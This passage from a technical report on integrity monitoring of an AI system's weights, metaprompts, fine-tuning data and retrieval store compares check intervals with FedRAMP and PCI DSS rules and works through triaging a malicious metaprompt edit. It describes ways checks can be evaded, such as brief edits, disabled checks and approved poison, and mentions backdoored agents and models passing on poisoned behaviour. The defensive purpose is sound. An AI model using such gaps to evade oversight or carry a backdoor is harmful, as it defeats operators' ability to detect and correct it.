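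The formula also assumes that a check always detects a change. This is reasonable for hashes but not for behavioural checks. If each check detects a permanent change with probability q, the average wait becomes T/2 + T(1 − q)/q, because an average of (1 − q)/q checks miss the change before one detects it, and each miss adds T days. The monthly salary test with 590 prompts (see "Checking models") has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 5%, so the average wait is 22.5 days. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the chance is 20% and the average wait is 135 days. Both figures assume new prompts each month, since the same prompts might miss the same change every time.

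### Reading a log once a month

A complete log lets a monthly check catch brief changes, but it doesn't shorten the delay in finding them. If somebody alters a metaprompt for three hours on 4 May, the log will still show it when the monitor reads it on 31 May. She will find the change if she matches every entry to a change record, whereas comparing the current text with the baseline had a 0.4% chance of catching it.

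By then the harm may be done. If the altered metaprompt let a fraudster confirm his own bank details, the company may have paid him weeks earlier. The company can at least use the log to identify which three hours to investigate, trace the answers staff received then, and warn the people who relied on them.

This works only if every way of changing the artefact leaves a log entry, the log keeps entries for longer than the interval between readings (some database logs don't), and nobody can edit old entries unnoticed. PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, covers the last condition in requirement 10.3.4. As reproduced on the website WithPCI, the requirement calls for change detection on audit logs so that nobody can alter stored entries without setting off an alert.

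### Intervals in other rules

The obvious precedent for a monthly check is FedRAMP's version of SI-7(1), the enhancement to SI-7 that covers when to run integrity checks. Published copies differ on whether it sets a monthly frequency. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* and Cloudaware's *SI-7(1) Integrity Checks (M)(H)* both list a FedRAMP value of "at least monthly", but another myctrl.tools page, *SI-7 (01) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, says that FedRAMP has set no value.

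The copies with a monthly value are out of date. FedRAMP's own page for the control now lists no assigned value. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), a FedRAMP notice from June, explains that FedRAMP decided to remove most of the values it had set for Rev5, its older certification route. Each cloud provider will instead record the interval it actually uses, for FedRAMP and the agencies to review. Existing providers must switch at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027, so some may still be working to the monthly value.

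The control currently allows a provider to check only at startup and set no regular interval. For Class C and Class D providers, an independent assessor would at least examine that choice, because FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the assessor to cover SI-7(1) every year.

Even under the old rule, monthly checks weren't meant to be enough by themselves. The continuous monitoring guide from FedRAMP (2018) required integrity scans after security-relevant events as well as every month. It also required providers to review their audit logs weekly and detect new equipment within five minutes. According to the June notice, FedRAMP generally took its values from older standards that two government departments had agreed before they used any commercial cloud services. The monthly interval was therefore inherited, and nothing in the notice indicates that anyone calculated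 it from how long attacks last.

FedRAMP is replacing Rev5 with a route called 20x, which relies much more on automation. *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the second phase of its pilot, requires providers to validate machine-based resources at least every seven days or every three days, apparently depending on the level of authorisation. Everything else needs validation every three months. *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes an indicator on automated services that persistently assess machine-based resources and restore their intended state. Since 13 October, FedRAMP has linked that indicator to SI-7(1), although it is optional for some providers.

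The payment card standard is stricter than FedRAMP's old rule. WithPCI's *11.5.2 A change-detection mechanism (for example, file integrity monitoring tools) is deployed* reproduces Requirement 11.5.2, which calls for comparing critical files at least once a week and for alerts when somebody changes, adds or deletes one without authorisation. A related requirement covers tampering with the web pages where customers enter their card details. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* gives the interval for those checks as a week, or whatever a targeted risk analysis supports.

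The current rule closest to a monthly one comes from the North American electricity industry. It requires companies to check for changes to their baseline configuration at least every 35 calendar days, and to document and investigate any unauthorised changes (myctrl.tools, *CIP-010-4 2.1*).

| Rule | Longest interval | Chance of catching a two-day change | Average wait for a permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|
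| FedRAMP 20x pilot, machine-based resources | 3 or 7 days | 67% or 29% | 1.5 or 3.5 days |
| PCI DSS 11.5.2 | 7 days | 29% | 3.5 days |
| FedRAMP's old value for SI-7(1) | About 30 days | 6.7% | 15 days |
| CIP-010-4 | 35 days | 5.7% | 17.5 days |
| FedRAMP's current SI-7(1) | The provider decides | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

The comparison is rough, because the 20x pilot covers a provider's security indicators in general and the other rules cover files or configurations. None of them was written for fine-tuning records or metaprompts. Still, they show that a month is among the longest intervals other schemes accept for a comparison that software can do.

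### The case for a monthly minimum

An organisation that defends a monthly minimum is relying on four premises:

1. Manipulation usually lasts long enough for a monthly check to find it.
2. The check can recognise the manipulation when it is there.
3. The company can tolerate the harm that builds up in a month.
4. More frequent checks would cost more than they are worth.

The first premise is plausible, because a swapped model is useful to an attacker only while the company runs it, and a poisoned record has to be in the dataset when the engineers train. But a brief change can have a permanent effect. If somebody alters the fine-tuning records for a single training run and then restores them, the new weights go through approval and become the baseline. A defender of the monthly check can fairly reply that daily comparison would probably miss this too, and that checking the training program's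 record of the data it read each month (see "Checking datasets") is enough to reveal the problem, though not to prevent it.

The second premise is true of any file on the manifest that somebody changes after approval, but not of poison that was already in the approved version. Checking more often would not help find that poison, so the company would do better to spend money on checks before approval than on more frequent ones afterwards.

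Whether a company can tolerate a month's harm depends on the artefact. If someone makes the assistant slightly ruder, the company can tolerate it for a month. If someone puts false bank details into the retrieval store and this loses the company £10,000 a day, it will lose £150,000 on average before the next monthly check, and £300,000 at worst. The usual answer is that monthly checks are only the minimum, and the company is free to check its payment documents every hour.

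In FedRAMP's experience, almost no providers use that freedom to exceed the values it assigned. Its June notice presents the argument that a minimum also becomes a ceiling, so if the rule says 30 days, everybody aims for 30 days. FedRAMP has read a great many security plans and its argument is a serious one, but the notice gives no figures. Its example is also ambiguous. A provider's commercial service might act daily while its government paperwork promises action only every 30 days, in which case the minimum has made the paperwork less accurate but hasn't slowed the checks. FedRAMP also hasn't given up on minimum intervals. The 20x pilot has them for machines, and the 2026 rules keep the three-month limit for everything else. The values FedRAMP has dropped are mostly old ones that no longer suit automated systems.

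The fourth premise can be tested with some arithmetic. Suppose each check costs c pounds, attacks that make a permanent change happen λ times a year, and each does h pounds of harm a day until a check finds it. The yearly cost of checking every T days is 365c/T for the checks plus λhT/2 for the harm. The total is lowest when

T = √(730c ÷ λh)

With one attack every ten years (λ = 0.1) and harm of £10,000 a day, the best interval for an automated comparison that costs £1 in computing time is 0.85 days, or about 20 hours. For a human review that costs £1,000 in salary, the best interval is 27 days, if the same attack rate and daily harm apply to the attacks that only a person would recognise. Nobody knows these inputs precisely, but because of the square root in the formula, errors in them change the best interval less than proportionally. If attacks are a quarter as frequent as the company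 thinks, the best intervals only double, to about 41 hours and 54 days.

So the fourth premise is roughly right for human review and wrong for comparing hashes. Comparing hashes daily is unlikely to swamp the monitor with alerts, because a permanent change without a change record needs one investigation whether software finds it the next day or the next month. Daily comparisons will also catch more brief changes, which is their purpose. Behavioural checks are different because each run can raise a false alarm by chance. At the 5% level, daily tests would give about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model, against fewer than one from monthly tests. To match the monthly number, the company would have to run each daily test at about the 0.16% level, and would then need many more prompts to detect the same change.

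It is therefore reasonable for people to read logs, judge approved changes and run large behavioural tests once a month, but a monthly interval is hard to justify for a comparison that a program can run overnight for only the cost of electricity.

### Checks at every load or change

Software can also run a check when something happens, instead of on a date. NIST's discussion of SI-7(1), which myctrl.tools reproduces, suggests some suitable moments. It mentions startup, restart, shutdown, the installation of new software and the discovery of a new threat. The example company could use these:

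- a server loads the model's weights
- the deployment script installs a plugin or a new version of the application
- the engineers start a training run
- somebody writes to a metaprompt, a permission or the retrieval store
- a researcher or supplier announces that a component the company uses has been compromised

The last of these would have mattered to users of LiteLLM, who had good reason to check on the day of the announcement instead of waiting for the end of the month.

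A check at loading runs before a change takes effect, whereas a periodic check, however frequent, can only shorten the time that the wrong model is in use.

Event-driven checks work best when there is only one way to make a change. Under FedRAMP's indicators, providers should, where reasonable, change machine-based resources by redeploying version-controlled copies rather than editing them in place. If the example company follows that practice, every legitimate change to a plugin passes through the deployment script, which can check it.

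| What happens | Monthly check alone | Checks at every load or change, plus a monthly human review |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the weights file, and the server restarts that night | Found after 15 days on average | The server refuses to load the file |
| Somebody edits a metaprompt for three hours | 0.4% chance of finding it | Found when the text is saved, or at the first request |
| Somebody changes the weights in memory | Found only if the check covers memory or outputs | No load takes place, so found only if the review covers memory or outputs |
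| An engineer approves a harmful update | The hash matches | The hash matches, but the reviewer may question the approval |
| Somebody switches off the automated checks | Not applicable | Found at the review, if the reviewer looks for missing entries |

Event-driven checks respond only to events that somebody thought of, and an attacker may find a way to change an artefact without triggering one. A server that runs for 90 days without restarting gets only one check in that time. The company should therefore also run a full comparison every night, which would find an altered file on disk even if no event had triggered a check.

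A month in which an automatic check is broken can also look just like a month with nothing to report. FedRAMP's pilot rules require providers to treat a failure of the validation process as a vulnerability in its own right, which seems a sensible rule to copy. The company can detect such failures by comparing the number of restarts with the number of startup checks. If the servers' records show 31 restarts in May and the integrity log has only 29 startup checks, the assistant loaded its weights twice without a check.

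The monthly review is a good time to do that count and to read the changes that took the authorised route, since the software will have passed all of them. The review may take as many hours as the old monthly check did, but with the comparisons automated, the reviewer no longer has to compute hashes. She can spend the time on questions that software can't answer, such as whether the person who approved a new plugin permission understood what it allowed.

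For fine-tuning data, checks should be timed to training runs more than to the calendar. If the company trains once a quarter, an altered record does no harm until the next run, and checking the exact copy that the training program is about to read will find it in time. Monthly checks are still somewhat useful, because it is easier to find out who altered a record three weeks ago than three months ago. If the company can do only one or the other, it should check on the morning of the training run.

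## From an alert to a confirmed finding

Suppose the example company runs its full review on 30 June. The comparison lists 10,000 changes since the May baselines: 8,700 edits to documents in the retrieval store, 1,250 new or altered fine-tuning records, 38 changed code files and 12 configuration changes. One is malicious. On 9 June, somebody added "or the supplier" to the finance metaprompt's rule on confirming bank details, so a fraudster can now confirm his own details. The company has no gateway that hashes outgoing prompts, so nothing caught the edit earlier, and the reviewer has to find it in the list.

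### Why most alerts are false

She could run a detector over the list, for instance a language model that reads each change and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose the detector catches 95% of malicious changes and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones. It will flag about 200 of the 9,999 harmless changes, and it has a 95% chance of flagging the malicious one. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

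(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0047

or about one in 210. Expecting most of an accurate detector's alerts to be real is known as the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare attacks are. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalising the problem, and calls it a primary driver of alert fatigue two decades later. Alert fatigue is what happens when reviewers see so many false alerts that they start to miss real ones.

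Improving the detector to catch every malicious change would barely help, because only one alert in 201 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would make one alert in 22 real.

The assumed attack rate of one malicious change in 10,000 is also high, since it means one a month at this company. If there were one a year, only about one alert in 2,500 would be real, and the reviewer would still spend 50 hours a month reading 200 alerts at 15 minutes each.

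### Matching changes to change records

It is better to start with the change records. Software looks for a record containing the hash of each new version and finds one for 9,960 of the 10,000 changes. The 40 changes without a record are 31 documents, five fine-tuning records, two plugin files and two configuration changes. The metaprompt edit is among them, so each has a one in 40 chance of being the malicious change before anyone has read it.

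*SLEUTH* (2018), which describes a system for reconstructing attacks from computer logs, offers a precedent for handling routine changes. It tested the system on several days of data from four servers that were not under attack. Routine updates changed several thousand program and script files in that time, and a single rule covered them. The rule trusted files installed by the operating system's standard update tools, because those tools verify each package's hash first.

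Matching edits against change records does not catch a malicious change that somebody approved. If a hurried colleague had approved the new wording of the finance metaprompt, the change record would contain the hash of the malicious text, and the software would remove the edit from the list.

| Method | Changes a person has to examine | Chance of flagging an unapproved malicious change | Chance of flagging an approved one |
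|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all changes | about 200 | 95% | 95% |
| Matching alone | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Matching, then the detector on the 40 | about 2 | 95% | 0% |
| Matching, plus the detector on the 9,960 approved changes | about 240 | 100% | 95% |

Matching changes to approvals saves work only because the reviewer stops checking the approved ones. A reasonable compromise is to keep checking those that could do the most harm. The reviewer can read the ten approved configuration changes herself and run the detector on perhaps 500 approved edits to documents about payments and passwords, which would add about ten alerts. She would still miss a malicious change that somebody approved outside these two groups.

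The saving also depends on staff keeping records. If they did not record 5% of harmless changes, about 500 changes would be left unmatched, and matching would create more work than the detector.

### Evidence on workload and accuracy

There seems to be no published figure for how many unexplained changes a monthly check of AI artefacts produces, or for how many turn out to be malicious, so the 40 in this example is an assumption. Evidence from ordinary computer security suggests that volume is a problem. Tripwire, which sells file integrity monitoring, concedes in *The Value of True File Integrity Monitoring* that for many users the term has become synonymous with "noise". Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that six rules in one security tool raised 15,060 alerts on a real company's network in a week that included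 a simulated attack.

Many of these alerts are accurate. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied the views of 21 security practitioners and found that most supposed false positives were true alarms with a legitimate explanation. Similarly, the other 39 changes on the company's list really happened. No record explains them, but somebody in the company probably can, so knowing whom to ask would help more than a more accurate detector.

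Designers of detection systems have paid little attention to the reviewer's time. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems, and only one took it into account.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that file integrity checks on the tools AI agents use can identify a change to the code but can't determine whether the update is malicious. Somebody still has to judge each update, because blocking all updates would also stop legitimate maintenance.

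### Ranking the unexplained changes

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises against handling incidents in order of arrival. It suggests ranking them by factors such as how critical the asset is, what the incident does to operations and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. For the 40 changes, the ranking might look like this:

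| Unexplained change | Worst plausible effect | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence in the finance metaprompt | Payments to a fraudster, which are hard to recover | Immediately |
| Two files in the calendar plugin | Staff data sent to an outside address | The same day |
| 31 documents in the retrieval store | False answers | The same day for payments and passwords, within a week for the rest |
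| Five fine-tuning records | A harmful habit in the next model | Before the next training run |
| A date format in another department's prompt template | Confusing dates | Within a week |

The reviewer should also consider how the changes relate to one another. Uetz and colleagues tested five signals for ranking alerts: severity, the number of alerts about the same machine or user, the variety of those alerts, their rarity, and whether they came at irregular times. Ranking by severity alone put a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time on average, compared with 92% for all five signals combined and 50% for a random order. Their alerts concerned computers and networks, and came from one company network and four test environments, but the idea probably also applies to changes in datasets, models, code and metaprompts. For example, a metaprompt edit is more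 worrying if the same account also loosened a payment permission that evening.

### Preserving evidence and testing the change

The reviewer reads the finance metaprompt and sees the three added words. Deleting them immediately could destroy evidence. If the application keeps only the current text and the time of the last edit, deleting the words overwrites both.

She can first limit the damage by switching off the assistant's permission to change bank details, which leaves the metaprompt as it is. She then copies the altered text, the database row, the audit log entries and the login records for the account that made the edit. She hashes each copy and notes who made it and when. NIST says organisations may not need formal chain-of-custody procedures for every incident but should preserve the integrity and origin of what they collect. If she suspected a change to weights in memory, she would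 also have to copy the memory before restarting the server, which would erase the only trace.

Some investigators let an attacker continue for a while to learn more. NIST warns that the attacker may use the delay to compromise other systems, and advises discussing the plan with the legal department first. A company that could lose money with every payment has little reason to let an attack continue.

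Next, she tests the altered metaprompt on an isolated copy of the assistant, with no outside network connection and a dummy payment plugin that records requests without carrying them out. She writes 20 prompts in which a supplier has phoned to confirm its own new bank details, and runs each one ten times on each version. If the approved version never changes the details and the altered one changes them 140 times out of 200, the edit clearly affects what the assistant does. Even if the results were the same, she couldn't clear the edit, because the wording is plainly weaker and other prompts might exploit it.

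She can now confirm the finding, because nobody approved the edit and the test shows that it weakens a control on payments. She doesn't have to prove that anybody meant harm, since NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes a violation of security policy. She doesn't know yet whether the engineer whose account was used made the edit herself or had her password stolen.

The other 39 changes might turn out to be 36 procedural breaches, two honest errors and one document change that nobody can explain. She should restore the approved version of that document but leave the case open, because she hasn't concluded that it was a false alarm.

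### Restoring the approved version

Every nightly backup since 9 June contains the altered sentence. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and here the safest source is the text that matches the signed May manifest. The company also has to find out how the edit got past review. If the application's account can write to metaprompts, for example, the attacker can make the edit again.

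She should then check the other five metaprompts and everything else the account touched. NIST warns that if investigators skip this search or do it superficially, an incident may continue unnoticed on other targets.

Restoring a metaprompt takes effect with the next request, but restoring a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the company would have to go back to an earlier model or train again. The log of data transformations that Banerjee and Aarne recommend can help investigators find where the poison entered. They also note that a compromised model can pass its behaviour to later models through the training data it writes. The investigation may therefore have to go from the altered records to the model trained on them, then to any answers that model drafted for the next dataset.

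### Tracing what the altered version affected

The altered metaprompt was in use for 21 days. Suppose the finance department sent 4,000 requests in that time, of which 60 concerned bank details and five led to a change of account. The company can call those five suppliers, using phone numbers it held before 9 June, and stop any payments that haven't gone out. It should also look for lasting traces of the other answers, such as memory entries or documents that the assistant wrote into the retrieval store.

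Confirming an alert is quick only if the company logs each request and the version of the metaprompt, model and plugins that handled it. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case in which a developer discovers that its coding agent has had a backdoor for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so companies have to treat every system updated in that period as compromised and rewrite years of work. A log could have shown which lines the agent wrote, though not which of them were poisoned.

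### Who should do the review

People who edit the artefacts shouldn't decide whether a change to them is suspicious. A dishonest editor would clear their own change, and an honest one might repeat their original mistake. An editor who thought "or the supplier" was a harmless convenience when typing it will probably still think so at the end of the month.

OWASP separates the roles of author, reviewer and deployer for changes before they go live. The monthly review needs a fourth person, or at least someone who had no part in the changes being examined. This reviewer also needs to understand the system, because an auditor who doesn't know the assistant can match hashes to records but may not see why three words in a metaprompt matter. NIST notes that asset owners can offer valuable insight into incidents, so the finance department should explain what its metaprompt is for, but the reviewer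 should decide whether to close the case.

A company with only two engineers can have each review the other's changes, and pay an outsider to recheck a sample. This is weaker, since the two may be friends or may both be in a hurry.

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise each change to a dataset, each update to a data filter and each new model put into use. They acknowledge that many of their proposed security measures slow work considerably. For the example company, it seems sensible to require two people to approve changes to metaprompts, permissions and weights, and to rely on written rules for most edits to the retrieval store.

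### Administrators and executives

Administrators can often change an artefact, the record of the change and the program that checks it. They need some of this access to do their jobs, so the company should give each of them a named account, send the logs to a machine they can't control, and have somebody else read them. Control SI-4(20) in the NIST catalogue covers additional monitoring of privileged users, but FedRAMP requires it only for Class D.

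Executives can also order somebody to skip the review. The company may need to allow this in an emergency, for instance when a metaprompt is leaking personal data at midnight and nobody else is awake. It can allow the override on conditions:

- The executive gives a written reason, and a different person makes the change.
- The software notifies somebody who doesn't report to that executive, such as the chair of the board's audit committee.
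- The change expires after 24 hours unless an independent reviewer approves it.

These rules won't stop a chief executive who is willing to dismiss everyone involved, but other people would see her do it.

NIST says to notify human resources if the evidence points to a malicious insider. It also says to restrict access to the investigation's records, which may name people who have done nothing wrong. In this case, the company should rule out a stolen password before accusing the engineer.

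### Records that an outsider could check

An auditor who arrives in December can't watch the June review, so she needs records that would have been hard to produce without doing it.

| Record | What it should contain | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every artefact, its owner and the location of the live copy | Look for a plugin or model in use that isn't listed |
| Baselines | The signed manifest for each month and who approved it | Choose ten artefacts and recompute their hashes |
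| Monthly results | The date, what the check covered, the number of changes and matches, and any check that failed to run | Compare the number of changes with the database's own log |
| Resolved alerts | The evidence, the explanation, who closed the case and when | Reopen a few and see whether she reaches the same conclusion |
| Planted-change tests | What somebody changed, whether the review found it and how long that took | Ask for a new test |

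The company should enter each month's results in a tamper-evident log and give the log's latest hash to someone outside the company, so that it can't fabricate a year of results just before the audit. The auditor should also consider whether the results are plausible. A year without procedural breaches is hard to believe in a company with thousands of changes a month. If a reviewer closed 40 alerts in five minutes, she can't have investigated them.

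Planting a change is the most direct way to test whether the review works. The NIST catalogue includes a version of this test for malware protection, SI-3(6), in which an organisation introduces known harmless code and verifies that the tool detects it and that the detection leads to an incident report. The second check is easy to forget, but detection doesn't help if nobody reads the alert. None of the FedRAMP classes requires this test.

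In the example company, someone outside the review team could change an invented supplier's phone number in the retrieval store and keep a sealed note of the new version's hash. Later she checks whether the comparison listed the change, whether the reviewer investigated it and what he concluded, then reverses the change. Other tests should be harder. She could attach a genuine change record to text that differs slightly from what the approver saw. She could also submit a dangerous change through the normal route to see whether anyone objects, provided she can block it before it goes live.

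Planting twelve changes a year gives only a rough measure of the review's detection rate. Even if the review catches all twelve, its true detection rate for changes of that kind could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.
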